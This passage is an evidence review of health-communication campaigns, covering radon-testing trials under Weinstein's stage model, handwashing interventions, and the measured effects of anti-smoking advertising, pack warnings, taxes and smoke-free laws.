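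### The stage model

Neil Weinstein suspected that even a well-informed person might need a different kind of help at each point on the way to acting. His precaution adoption process model, which Weinstein and Sandman (1992), in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process*, set out in full, has seven stages. A person may be

1. unaware of the issue,
2. aware of it but not engaged,
3. undecided about acting,
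4. decided against acting,
5. decided in favour but not yet acting,
6. acting, or
7. keeping the action up.

Stage 4, deciding not to act, is not on the path to action, which runs through stages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Stage 7 is for habits that need maintaining. Most other theories combine a person's beliefs into a single score for how likely they are to act, so they imply that anything that raises the score brings anyone closer to acting. Weinstein's model implies that a message can be very effective at one stage and useless at the next.

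Three studies in New Jersey gave the model some support. Among people who said they planned to test for radon, 24% to 28% later tested or ordered a kit. Among everyone else, 2% to 5% did, except in one study where 13% of the undecided did. People who planned to test differed in their beliefs about risk from those who didn't. But among those who planned to test, nothing Weinstein and Sandman measured predicted who would do it. When they asked planners why they hadn't tested yet, 43% said they didn't know which test was best.

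One of these studies tested the effect of a warning on 647 households. Half got a telephone call and a personal letter warning that they lived in a high-risk area and had a substantial chance of a high radon reading. The other half got a call and a letter of thanks, with a promise of general information. Everyone got an order form for a $23 test kit. About 15% ordered one, and the warning made no difference to the order rate.

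People who had decided against testing were a harder audience than people who had never thought about it. They knew more about radon and worried less. Of this group, 39% said the risk was exaggerated, compared with at most 18% at any other stage. A campaign that treats everyone who hasn't tested as uninformed will waste much of its effort on people who have already decided against testing.

Surveys cannot show that a message moved anyone from one stage to another, so Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues ran an experiment in Columbus, Ohio, reported in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (1998). Between 64% and 75% of homes there exceeded the EPA's action level for radon, and nobody had campaigned about it for eight years. Volunteers watched a six-minute video of basic facts. The researchers kept those who then said they were undecided about testing or had decided to test,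 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got a five-minute video about high radon levels in local homes. Another got a video on how to choose, buy and use a test kit, with a form for ordering one at $7. A third group got both videos and the form, and the fourth got neither. Interviewers telephoned participants nine or ten weeks after they returned their questionnaires. The final sample was 1,897 people.

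| Starting point | What they did | Neither video | Local risk | How to test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Decided to test, or went further | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided | Ordered a kit | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Already decided to test | Ordered a kit | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The video about local risk more than doubled the share of undecided people who decided to test, but it did not increase their test orders. The video would have looked successful if only intentions had been measured. Among people who had already decided to test, the how-to video and its order form quadrupled orders, and adding information about risk made no reliable difference.

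If people have to decide before they act, an undecided person's chance of ordering a kit should equal the chance of deciding multiplied by the chance that a decided person orders. For the how-to video, this calculation predicts that 11.8% of undecided people would order (36.4% × 32.5%), and 10.1% did. For both videos, it predicts 19.5%, and 18.7% ordered. Weinstein and colleagues regard this as impressive support. The fit is worse for the group without a second video, where the prediction is 1.5% and 5.1% ordered, but the difference is about five people. The researchers say they have not proved that the stages exist, because a complicated enough equation could produce the same pattern.

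They also call the risk information superfluous for people who had already decided. That is right for this sample, in which 71% had decided, but the sample was unusual. When interviewers first phoned homeowners in Columbus, before anyone had seen a video, 20.4% were undecided and 7.9% planned to test. If an audience with that ratio responded in the same way, the how-to video alone would produce about 16 orders per 100 people, and both videos about 23. Risk information is therefore more useful to a campaign aimed at the general public than the experiment first suggests, provided that an order form comes with it.

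The effects may be smaller outside the study, because more than three-quarters of the participants were college graduates and the researchers asked them to watch each video twice. Even these viewers discounted what they heard. They heard in the video on local risk that 73% of homes in the area had high levels, but on average they put the chance for their own home at 54%. They also raised their estimates more for their neighbours' homes than for their own.

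### Letters, an app and repeated encounters

Rewriting a letter is more practical for most agencies than posting videos to every household. For *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*, Timmons and Lunn (2023) worked with Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, which offers free tests by post. They picked 3,500 households at random from areas where the agency expects more than one home in five to exceed the national radon limit, and divided them into four groups of 875.

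The first group got the agency's usual letter, which said that the household was in a high-radon area and could have a free test by returning a form. The second group got a new letter that made the same offer but said that the agency had "reserved" a test for the household, stated that one in five homes in such areas had high levels, and gave a deadline. It was also a fifth shorter and came with one page of background information instead of two. The third group got the new letter in an envelope with a picture of a handwritten sticky note. The fourth got the same letter and envelope, plus a radon map of the county.

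| Version | Households that asked for a test |
|---|---|
| Usual letter | 21.9% |
| New letter | 32.6% |
| New letter, new envelope | 29.9% |
| New letter, new envelope, map | 25.7% |

These percentages exclude the 13% of letters that never arrived. The new letter raised requests by 10.7 percentage points, and with about 760 delivered letters in each group, the true gain probably lies between 6 and 15 points. The envelope had no detectable effect. The map may have reduced requests, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = .08). Timmons and Lunn suspect that the map gave people a task, finding their own house and reading the legend, and that anyone who put it off never came back to the letter. Households with the map that did reply took a median of 7 days, against 11 for the others, so the researchers might have recommended the map if the trial had ended after two weeks.

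The new letter changed several things at once, so nobody can say which of them worked. It left out the old letter's references to removing radon, even though fear-appeal research found that messages did better when they explained that the remedy works. The higher response fits the stage model, since a household deciding whether to accept a free test doesn't yet need to know about the pipes and fans used to remove radon. But it doesn't show that leaving out radon removal helped, and people with a high reading will need to hear about it later.

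Kit orders are also an incomplete measure of testing, as a small trial in Grand Forks, North Dakota, showed. The average home there has about nine times the typical American radon level. For *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing*, Kim, Scheffer-Wentz and colleagues (2023) recruited parents from a daycare centre and people those parents invited. They gave 52 participants a smartphone app about radon and posted EPA brochures to another 52. Both groups could order a free test kit. App users learned slightly more, and 36 of them ordered a kit, compared with 28 in the brochure group. But only 14 app users sent the kit back to the laboratory, compared with 19 in the brochure group.

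The app group ordered more radon tests, but the brochure group finished more. Of everyone assigned to each group, 37% finished a test with the brochures and 27% with the app. With so few people, the difference in finished tests could easily be chance. The brochure group was also richer, despite the random assignment, and richer people ordered more tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that a brochure in the house reminds people of the kit, whereas an app is easy to forget. They had not expected the result and say that it needs confirming.

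Most people in a Canadian survey got a radon test kit only after repeated encounters with information about radon. Cholowsky, Irvine and colleagues (2021), in *The efficacy of public health information for encouraging radon gas awareness*, asked 2,390 people in a testing programme how many encounters they recalled. One in five recalled a single encounter, 65% recalled two to five, 11% six to ten, and 4% more than ten. Nearly everyone who acted after one encounter did so within three months, while most of those who needed six or more took from six months to more than four years. Men took longer than women, and people in engineering, architecture and real estate took longer than those with no special knowledge.

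The survey doesn't show that a campaign should reach everyone five times, because all the respondents had joined a testing programme. Many other Canadians may have heard about radon ten times and done nothing, and a comparison with them might show that the number of encounters hardly matters. Nobody assigned the encounters at random, the respondents counted them from memory, sometimes years later, and only 32% of the people invited gave complete answers.

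The same weakness affects the survey's finding that only 15% of respondents said pressure from friends, family or partners had been important in their decision. In New Jersey, Weinstein and Sandman found that people whose acquaintances worried about radon were more likely to plan a test, even after allowing for their own level of concern. People may be poor judges of how much others influence them, or worried people may choose worried friends.

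### Handwashing and the missing sensory cue

A household can usually find out with one test whether it has a radon problem, but people need to wash their hands several times a day and have no kit that shows when their hands carry germs. Most people have heard that soap removes germs, so ignorance isn't the main obstacle. Campaigners have therefore looked for something people feel or notice at the moment they could wash their hands.

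Disgust is an obvious candidate for motivating handwashing. People recoil from faeces, rotting food and other people's bodily fluids, all of which can spread disease, without thinking about disease. Disgust also spreads by contact, so food seems spoiled once a dirty hand has touched it. If a message can get people to imagine what is on a hand that looks clean, disgust can prompt them to wash it even when they can't see or smell anything wrong.

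The best test of this idea took place in 14 villages in Andhra Pradesh, southern India. In *Effect of a behaviour-change intervention on handwashing with soap in India (SuperAmma)*, Biran, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) randomly chose seven villages for a campaign and used the other seven for comparison. The campaign relied on emotion instead of lessons about disease. Its heroine was SuperAmma, a mother who teaches her son good manners, including handwashing, and sees him do well in life, and its comic villain was a man who makes sweets with filthy hands. Villagers watched an animated film and short plays, and many pledged in public to wash with soap.

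Observers sat in homes and recorded what people did after using the toilet or cleaning a child, and before preparing food or eating. At the start, people used soap on 1% or 2% of these occasions. Six weeks after the campaign, the figure was 19% in the campaign villages and 4% in the others. After six months, it was 37% and 6%. The comparison villages then got a shorter version of the campaign, and at twelve months the figure was 29% in both groups.

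Observers watched both the campaign villages and the comparison villages, so being watched would not by itself explain the difference in handwashing. But the campaign may have taught villagers what the observers hoped to see, and they may have washed more because someone was watching. The design also cannot separate the effect of disgust from the effects of the campaign's other ingredients. Besides the sweet-maker, the campaign used a mother's hope for her child and a public pledge, from which people learn that their neighbours intend to wash.

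An experiment in British motorway service stations did separate these motives, without anyone watching. For *Experimental pretesting of hand-washing interventions in a natural setting* (2009), Judah, Aunger and colleagues fitted washrooms with sensors that counted each entry and each use of soap. Electronic screens showed short messages based on seven psychological themes, or stayed blank. The sensors recorded nearly 200,000 visits. When the screen was blank, about 32% of men and 64% of women used soap.

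Men responded most to messages that aroused disgust, such as "Soap it off or eat it later", which raised their soap use by 9.8%. For women, these messages were not reliably better than a blank screen. Reminders of what women already knew, such as that water alone doesn't kill germs, worked best for them and raised their soap use by 9.4%. These are relative increases, equal to about 3 more soap users in every 100 men and 6 more in every 100 women. The most effective single message for both sexes was "Is the person next to you washing with soap?"

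That question is about a social norm, meaning what people believe others do and expect of them. A norm can stand in for a sensory cue because someone who can't see the germs on his hands can still see whether a stranger has noticed him leaving without washing them.

Campaigns can also address this problem by making the contamination visible. Television advertisements in Ghana showed mothers coming out of the toilet with a purple stain on their hands, which then spread to whatever they touched, including their children's food. In *Marketing hygiene behaviours* (2008), Scott, Schmidt and colleagues found that women who had seen or heard the campaign reported washing with soap more often. This is weaker evidence than the village trial because the women reported their own behaviour and were not randomly assigned to see the advertisements. A radon reading also makes contamination visible, but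 a household gets one only after testing, which is what the campaign asks it to do.

Doctors and nurses know about germs but still skip handwashing. Adam Grant and David Hofmann suspected that warning staff about their own health would not help, because people who work around the sick every day and rarely catch anything come to feel immune. For *It's Not All About Me* (2011), they put up signs by the soap and gel dispensers in a hospital. One sign said that hand hygiene prevents "you" from catching diseases, and another replaced "you" with "patients". A third had a slogan that mentioned neither.

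The sign about patients increased soap and gel use by about 45%. In a second experiment, in which colleagues secretly watched the staff, it raised the share of occasions on which they cleaned their hands from about 81% to 89%. The sign about the reader's own health had no reliable effect in either experiment. Both measurements covered only a couple of weeks in one hospital, and staff may stop noticing a sign after a month.

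In the pooled experiments on fear, messages worked better when they told people that they were personally susceptible. The hospital result suggests an exception. When people have good evidence that a danger won't harm them, or think they do, it may be easier to interest them in somebody else's risk. The Ottawa parents who worried about a child sleeping in the basement fit this explanation, but nobody has tested appeals to personal risk against appeals to other people's risk for radon.

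### How much behaviour changed, and for how long

| Trial | What was compared | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus (Weinstein and colleagues), people who had decided to test | How-to video and order form, against no second video | Kit orders 32.5% against 8.0% | After 9 to 10 weeks |
| Ireland (Timmons and Lunn) | New letter against usual letter | Test requests 32.6% against 21.9% | Within about 5 weeks |
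| Grand Forks (Kim and colleagues) | App against brochures | Finished tests 27% against 37%, possibly chance | Over about 3 months |
| Indian villages (Biran and colleagues) | Campaign against no campaign | Washing with soap 37% against 6% | After 6 months |
| Service stations (Judah and colleagues), men | Disgust message against blank screen | Soap use about 35% against 32% | During the same visit |
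| Hospital (Grant and Hofmann) | After the sign about patients against before | Hand cleaning about 89% against 81% | Within about 2 weeks |

The largest gains came where people already had some motive and the researchers removed an obstacle, or where a whole community took part. A line of text on a screen or a sign changed behaviour by 3 to 8 percentage points. Gains this small can still be worthwhile, because a sign costs almost nothing and thousands of people pass it.

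An increase in radon test orders leads to a much smaller increase in repaired homes. In Ireland, the new letter brought in about 107 more requests per 1,000 letters delivered than the old one. If all 107 households finished the test and one in five had a high reading, the agency would find about 21 more dangerous homes. At the repair rate that Hevey cites, one in five, four of those would be repaired. If only about half the kits came back, as in Grand Forks, the number repaired would fall to two. The agency should still use the new letter, since it costs no more to post, but a campaign to reduce lung cancer has more to gain from getting repairs done in the other 17 homes, where people would know their radon is high but not fix it.

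Very few trials have tried to help people at that point. Apers, Vandebosch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Designing Communication*, conclude that campaigns have raised testing a little and left repairs mostly unchanged. They describe Irish focus groups in which people who had repaired their homes thought the cost reasonable, while people with high readings who had done nothing thought it too high. Either the cost stopped the second group, or they used it as an acceptable reason to put the work off. Telephone counselling may help. *Factors Associated with Residential Radon Testing Intentions* describes a trial with smokers in which those with high readings who got it were more likely to test again and to try to reduce the radon. Timing may also matter, since *Communicating the risk from radon* cites a study in which testing and repairs were much more common when people got the information during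 a house sale.

How long a campaign's effect lasts matters less for radon than for handwashing, because a radon fan keeps working once it is installed, while people have to keep washing their hands. Of these handwashing trials, only the one in Indian villages followed people for long. Its effect grew between six weeks and six months, perhaps because people saw their neighbours washing and came to think of it as normal. By twelve months, handwashing had fallen from 37% to 29%. The comparison villages had received their own campaign by then, so the trial cannot show how much of the habit would have lasted through a second year.

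## What anti-smoking campaigns did to smoking

The Indian handwashing trial lost its comparison group once the other villages got the campaign too. A national anti-smoking campaign lacks one from the start, because television reaches nearly everyone at once. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) reports that 9% of American adults smoked in 2025, down from 42% in the mid-1960s. It credits taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

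### Measuring a campaign that reaches everyone

The simplest method is to interview the same smokers before and after a campaign, which researchers call a before-and-after cohort. If more of them try to quit afterwards, the campaign may be the reason, but a tax, a rival campaign or the time of year could also explain the change.

Researchers can better estimate a campaign's effect when some places see more advertising than others. They measure the amount of advertising in gross rating points, which *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?* defines as the percentage of an audience reached multiplied by the number of times they saw the advertisement. An advertisement that reaches half the audience twice scores 100 points, an average of one viewing per person.

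Suppose people in one city see a campaign's advertisements 20 times on average and smoking falls by 3 percentage points, while people in another city see them 10 times and smoking falls by 2. If smoking would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both cities, the ten extra viewings reduced it by 1 point. If every ten viewings have the same effect, the advertisements account for 2 of the 3 points in the first city and 1 of the 2 in the second, and something else, such as a national tax, accounts for the remaining point in each. This estimate is wrong if officials bought more advertising where people were already quitting. It also misses any effect the campaign had equally everywhere, such as through national news coverage.

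Evaluators get a clearer comparison when some places don't receive the campaign at all. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, traces the country's evaluations back to a trial in the early 1980s that compared Sydney, which got the "Quit. For Life" campaign, with Melbourne, which didn't. Asking people which ads they remember is the weakest method, since smokers who are thinking of quitting probably pay more attention to the ads.

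### Doubt, the Surgeon General and free airtime

Anti-smoking campaigners also had an organised opponent. In December 1953, after researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on mice gave them tumours, the heads of the main American tobacco firms met in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which thought that flat denials would fail and advised them to stress scientific disagreement and call for more research. The next month, the tobacco firms published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It disputed the evidence and promised to pay for studies through a new research committee. For decades afterwards, the firms publicised scientists who questioned the link with cancer, and an executive at Brown & Williamson described doubt as "our product" in a 1969 memo.

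This could work even on smokers who doubted that cigarettes were safe, as long as they thought scientists disagreed. The apparent disagreement gave them a respectable reason to put off quitting, and they felt no worse after another year of smoking. In effect, the industry supplied the arguments for defensive avoidance. Gallup found that 44% of Americans in 1958 and 78% in 1968 thought smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody can say how much sooner they would have believed it without the industry's efforts. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the firms had spent half a century deceiving the public about the health effects of smoking.

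The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, prepared for this opposition when he set up a committee on smoking and health. He let the industry reject any proposed member, which made it harder to call the committee biased. The committee's January 1964 report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. ABC News' *The rise and fall of America's deadly love affair with the cigarette* (2026) calls the report a watershed that helped lead to warning labels, a ban on cigarette commercials and limits on where people could smoke.

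The effect on sales was much smaller. Consumption per adult fell from 4,345 cigarettes in 1963 to 4,194 in 1964, a drop of 3.5%, and was back up to 4,287 by 1966. An evaluator who looked only at sales two years later would have concluded that the report had little effect.

Repeated messages seem to have done more. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, ruled that stations showing cigarette commercials had to give free airtime to the case against smoking. The Week's *Quit-smoking ads are being put out* links the rule to a fall in consumption. Stations ran roughly one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials, and consumption per adult fell by 7%, from 4,280 cigarettes in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from January 1971, which also ended the stations' duty to give free airtime.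 By 1973 consumption had risen to 4,148.

The free messages may have reduced smoking by more than the commercials increased it. Consumption fell when the messages began and rose when most of them stopped, which is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But many states raised cigarette taxes in the late 1960s, and after the ban the firms moved their advertising budgets into magazines and billboards. The economist Kenneth Warner judged in *The Effects of the Antismoking Campaign on Cigarette Consumption* (1977) that single events such as the 1964 report had small, passing effects. He estimated that without all the publicity and the policies that supported it, consumption in 1975 would have been 20% to 30% higher.

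### The truth campaign

Teenagers are a difficult audience for this kind of warning, because cancer at 60 means little to a 15-year-old and part of the appeal of a cigarette is that adults disapprove of it. In 1998 Florida tried another approach with a campaign called "truth", which told teenagers that tobacco executives had lied and were trying to manipulate them. The advertisements encouraged teenagers who wanted to defy adults to defy these executives, and did not tell anyone to stop smoking.

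Florida's anti-smoking programme began with a budget of $78 million, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*. Bauer and colleagues (2000) found that in two years the share of pupils who smoked fell from 18.5% to 11.1% in middle schools and from 27.4% to 22.6% in high schools. But the programme also worked through schools and communities, and cigarette firms raised their prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the advertisements. The state had cut the budget to $1 million by 2003.

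By then there was a national version. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* describes how a new organisation, funded by the 1998 legal settlement between the states and the five largest cigarette manufacturers, took over the name. In one of its best-known advertisements, young people piled up 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters, one for each American that tobacco killed in a day.

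Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared school surveys from media markets with different levels of exposure to the truth campaign. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of pupils who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0%, and they attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, to the campaign. Markets with less exposure tended to be rural and poorer, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences. Farrelly's team later followed individuals and estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 teenagers from starting to smoke over four years.

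A longer study, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, followed 18-year-olds for a year or two and found no evidence that seeing the advertisements affected whether they started smoking. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the campaign aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds, and people who have not smoked by 18 are already less likely to start. The researchers suspect that the campaigns had an effect that faded. If so, some of the 450,000 may have started smoking a few years later.

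It is also unclear how well this approach works for adults or for other industries. *‘Gambling products are designed to be addictive’* (Spicer, Peixoto De Andrade and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages about the gambling industry on 4,094 British gamblers. The gamblers generally believed the messages and rated them more favourably when they came later in the experiment, which may mean that repeating the theme helps. But the study measured only what people thought of the messages, the lowest rung of the ladder, and many of the gamblers still saw gambling harm as a matter of personal responsibility. Using this approach against AI companies would raise another difficulty because some critics think the companies benefit from talk of extinction.

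### "Think. Don't Smoke" and the anti-drug campaign

Philip Morris started its own youth campaign in December 1998 under the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke". *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly et al., 2002) surveyed teenagers by telephone before the national truth campaign and again after ten months. Teenagers who had seen truth advertisements held stronger anti-smoking attitudes, while those who had seen Philip Morris's generally did not, and they were more open to smoking.

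Causation in that last result could run the other way, because teenagers who were curious about smoking may have paid more attention to the advertisements. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, which followed the same teenagers over time, had less negative results for the Philip Morris campaign. Remembering the campaign was associated with stronger anti-smoking beliefs among teenagers at low risk of smoking, who least needed persuading, but not among those at high risk. Truth worked about equally well for both groups.

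The slogan is an order, so reactance theory would predict that teenagers would resist it. But the advertisements also gave them few reasons to obey, such as what smoking does to the body, and no experiment has separated the effects of these two faults.

There is better evidence that another set of industry advertisements, which told parents to talk to their children about smoking, did harm. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) measured how many of these advertisements had run in each media market, which avoids relying on teenagers' memories. Among pupils in the tenth and twelfth grades (mostly aged 15 to 18), each extra viewing raised the odds of having smoked in the past month by about 12%. Older teenagers may have resented the suggestion that they needed a talk from their parents, or concluded that smoking was for grown-ups.

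Unlike tobacco firms, the US government had no commercial reason to run a weak campaign. It spent nearly $1 billion on its National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, much of it on warnings about marijuana. For *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*, Robert Hornik and colleagues (2008) interviewed national samples of young people up to four times, with 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. Of these young people, 94% recalled seeing at least one of the advertisements a month, and they typically recalled two or three a week.

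Because almost everyone had seen the advertisements, the researchers compared young people who recalled a lot of them with those who recalled few, after adjusting for many other differences. Most comparisons showed no effect, and the few effects they found were the opposite of what was intended. Those who recalled more advertisements at one interview were less determined to avoid marijuana at the next, and thought other people disapproved of it less. Those who recalled more at the third interview were more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth.

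The researchers reported that result as a gamma of 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.22. This means that among pairs of young people who differed both in how many advertisements they had seen and in whether they had started, the one who started had seen more in about 55.5% of pairs (95% interval 50% to 61%). With no relationship, it would be 50%. A boomerang effect of this size would be small, and it appeared between only one of several pairs of interviews, so chance could explain it, but it's much harder to argue that the campaign helped.

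One explanation is reactance, but Hornik and colleagues found more support for the idea that the advertisements made marijuana look common. If the government keeps telling teenagers to resist a drug, they may reasonably conclude that many of their friends are taking it. The same mechanism worked in a campaign's favour in the motorway washrooms, where a question about the next person at the basin got people to use soap.

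The government changed its approach in 2005 with a campaign called "Above the Influence", which presented staying off drugs as a form of independence. Slater and colleagues (2011) found that about 8% of teenagers who knew the campaign took up marijuana, against 12% of those who did not. This fits the idea that the truth campaign succeeded by appealing to independence, but the study can't confirm that idea because it compared teenagers by whether they remembered "Above the Influence".

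### Tips From Former Smokers

The longest recent test of frightening advertisements is Tips From Former Smokers, which the CDC launched in March 2012. It showed real people who had lost a voice box, a jaw or a limb to smoking. Many of the advertisements ended with a free number to call for help quitting, so viewers got a remedy along with the threat, as Witte's model recommends.

McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, interviewed 3,051 smokers before and after the campaign's first three months. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, an increase of about 1.64 million people nationwide. Of all those who tried, 13.4% were not smoking at the second interview. Applying that rate to the additional 1.64 million gives the estimate of 220,000 people who quit.

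The published interval for that estimate, 159,000 to 282,000, makes it look more certain than it is. Those two figures are 1.64 million multiplied by 9.7% and 17.2%, the ends of the interval for the 13.4%. The calculation therefore treats the 1.64 million extra quit attempts as a known number and attributes all of them to the campaign. There was no comparison group to check that attribution. McAfee told Reuters Health, in Consultant360's *U.S. anti-smoking ads tied to 1.6 million quit attempts*, that his team had looked for rival campaigns and had ruled out a seasonal effect.

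A year later the CDC ran a randomized experiment. It bought about 800 rating points of advertising nationwide and another 1,600 in 67 of 190 media markets, chosen at random, so those markets got three times as much advertising as the rest. It excluded the 20 largest markets because advertising there costs too much. In the markets with extra advertising, 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. The p-value was just under 0.04, which implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 8 percentage points. The difference was far larger among African Americans, 50.9% against 31.8%, though results for subgroups are less reliable. Because the markets were assigned at random, this is the best evidence that the advertisements caused people to try to quit, though it doesn't show how many succeeded.

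Other evaluations used differences in advertising dose that were not randomised. Davis, Alexander and colleagues (2015), in *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines*, found that each extra 100 rating points a week brought 89 more calls a week in a typical area code when the advertisements gave the quitline number. Calls are recorded, so this measure does not depend on anyone's memory. From 2012 to 2023, the campaign generated more than 2 million additional calls, according to the Smoking Cessation Leadership Center's summary of an evaluation published in 2025. Because earlier studies had relied on a panel of internet users, Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, looked for the link between dose and quit attempts in a separate government survey and found it there too.

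The largest estimates of the campaign's effect are totals over several years. *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2018) used the estimated effect of each dose on quit attempts to calculate that 522,000 quits from 2012 to 2015 would last six months. *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) extended the period to 2018 and estimated 16.4 million attempts and about 1 million lasting quits, or about one lasting quit for every sixteen attempts. These are estimates from models, and most of them come from the agency that ran the campaign and the research institute it hired.

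Even a million quits would be a modest part of the fall in adult smoking, from about 18% to 14% between 2012 and 2018. With some 250 million adults in the country, a million quits is 0.4 percentage points, or about a tenth of the fall, if nobody relapsed. *Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* (Sims, Salway and colleagues, 2014) analysed monthly surveys of more than 80,000 adults and attributed a similar share of England's fall in smoking, about 13%, to government advertising.

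The campaign was still cheap. At its recent budget of $65 million a year, a million quits in seven years cost about $450 each. If nine in ten of those people would have quit anyway, each quit the campaign caused cost about $4,500, which is still very little for ending a habit that kills about half of those who keep it up.

### Pictures on the pack

Warnings on cigarette packs are harder to avoid than advertisements, because someone who smokes a pack a day handles it about 20 times. Many countries therefore print photographs of diseased lungs or rotting feet on packs. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 people and found that pictures did better than text on 20 of 23 outcomes. Most of these outcomes were reactions such as attention, feelings and intentions.

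Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) put labels on the cigarette packs of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina for four weeks. Half got pictures on the front and back, and the other half got one of the existing text warnings on the side. Of those with pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. The odds of having quit were 1.53 times as high with the pictures, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 2.29, so the true effect on quitting may be very small.

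The pictures also annoyed people. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2018) analysed the same smokers' reactions and found that pictures aroused more unpleasant feelings and more reactance than text. Smokers' estimates of their own risk did not change. The unpleasant feelings strengthened smokers' intentions to quit more than reactance weakened them, so a campaigner who dropped the pictures because smokers complained would have made a mistake.

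A second trial was less encouraging. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) supplied packs for three months to 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic warnings made the packs less attractive and got people thinking about quitting, but had no effect on whether they quit or how much they smoked. With about 120 people in each group, the trial was too small to detect the two-point difference that Brewer and colleagues found. Its smokers also resemble the New Jersey householders who had decided against testing for radon and were hard to persuade with warnings. Another analysis from the trial, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*, found that smokers hid their packs more often while the packs carried pictures of gangrene or a hole in the throat, which is a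 literal form of defensive avoidance.

American cigarette packs still carry only text warnings, partly because of an argument about which outcome the warnings should change. Congress ordered pictures in 2009. Willett (2026) gives the history in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court opinion. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) justified its first rule by saying it would reduce smoking. Another court struck that rule down because the agency had not shown that it would. In 2020 the FDA issued a second rule with a more modest aim, saying that its only purpose was to improve public understanding. That aim survived the constitutional challenge. But the new rule required eleven warnings where Congress had listed nine, and in August 2026 the appeals court kept the rule on hold for that reason. A court in Georgia has also struck the rule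 down because the FDA did not disclose some of its data.

Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, complains in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) that the rule contains no estimate of lives saved. He argues that such pictures work, citing the 140 countries that require them. Those requirements show that governments believe in the warnings, but the trials are better evidence of the effect.

### Taxes and smoke-free laws

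The effect of a tax is easier to measure than the effect of an advertisement. A state raises its tax on a known date, often while a neighbouring state does not, so economists can compare sales in the two. Their studies of many such changes show that in rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically cuts the number of cigarettes sold by about 4%. Roughly half of this drop comes from fewer people smoking, and the rest from smokers buying less.

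Laws against smoking indoors also seem to have large effects. Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002) reviewed 26 studies of workplaces and found that when a workplace became entirely smoke-free, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who continued smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Some of these studies compared different workplaces, whose staff may have differed from the start.

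| Measure | Estimated reduction in smoking | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| truth, 1999 to 2002 | 1.6 percentage points among school pupils | Places with more advertising differed from the rest |
| Tips, 2012 to 2018 | About 0.4 points among adults | Calculated from a model, and assumes nobody relapsed |
| English advertising, 2002 to 2010 | Less than 1 point among adults | Other policies changed in the same years |
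| A 10% rise in price | About 0.3 points, if 14% of adults smoke | Some smokers buy in a cheaper state |
| Smoke-free workplaces | 3.8 points among employees | Staff may have differed beforehand |

A 10% price rise thus does nearly as much as seven years of Tips, and many tax increases are larger. In 2025 Indiana added $2.00 to the tax on a pack, according to the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026*. If a pack cost $7 before, the price rose by 29%, and sales should fall by about 11%.

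In an Australian study, Wakefield and colleagues (2008) analyzed the effects of advertising and price together, using monthly surveys from 1995 to 2006. They found that the smoking rate fell by 0.3 percentage points when people saw anti-smoking advertisements about four times a month on average. Raising the price of a pack by 0.03% of average weekly earnings had the same effect. The effect of the advertising wore off within months, so it had to continue. A tax stays in force, although inflation reduces its real value if the legislature sets it as a fixed amount per pack.

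New York State had a similar experience. *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* reports that smoking there fell over the period but levelled off in 2008 and 2009, as the state cut its advertising. Other policies are harder to blame for the pause, because the state had raised its cigarette tax by $1.25 a pack in June 2008, which should have sped up the decline.

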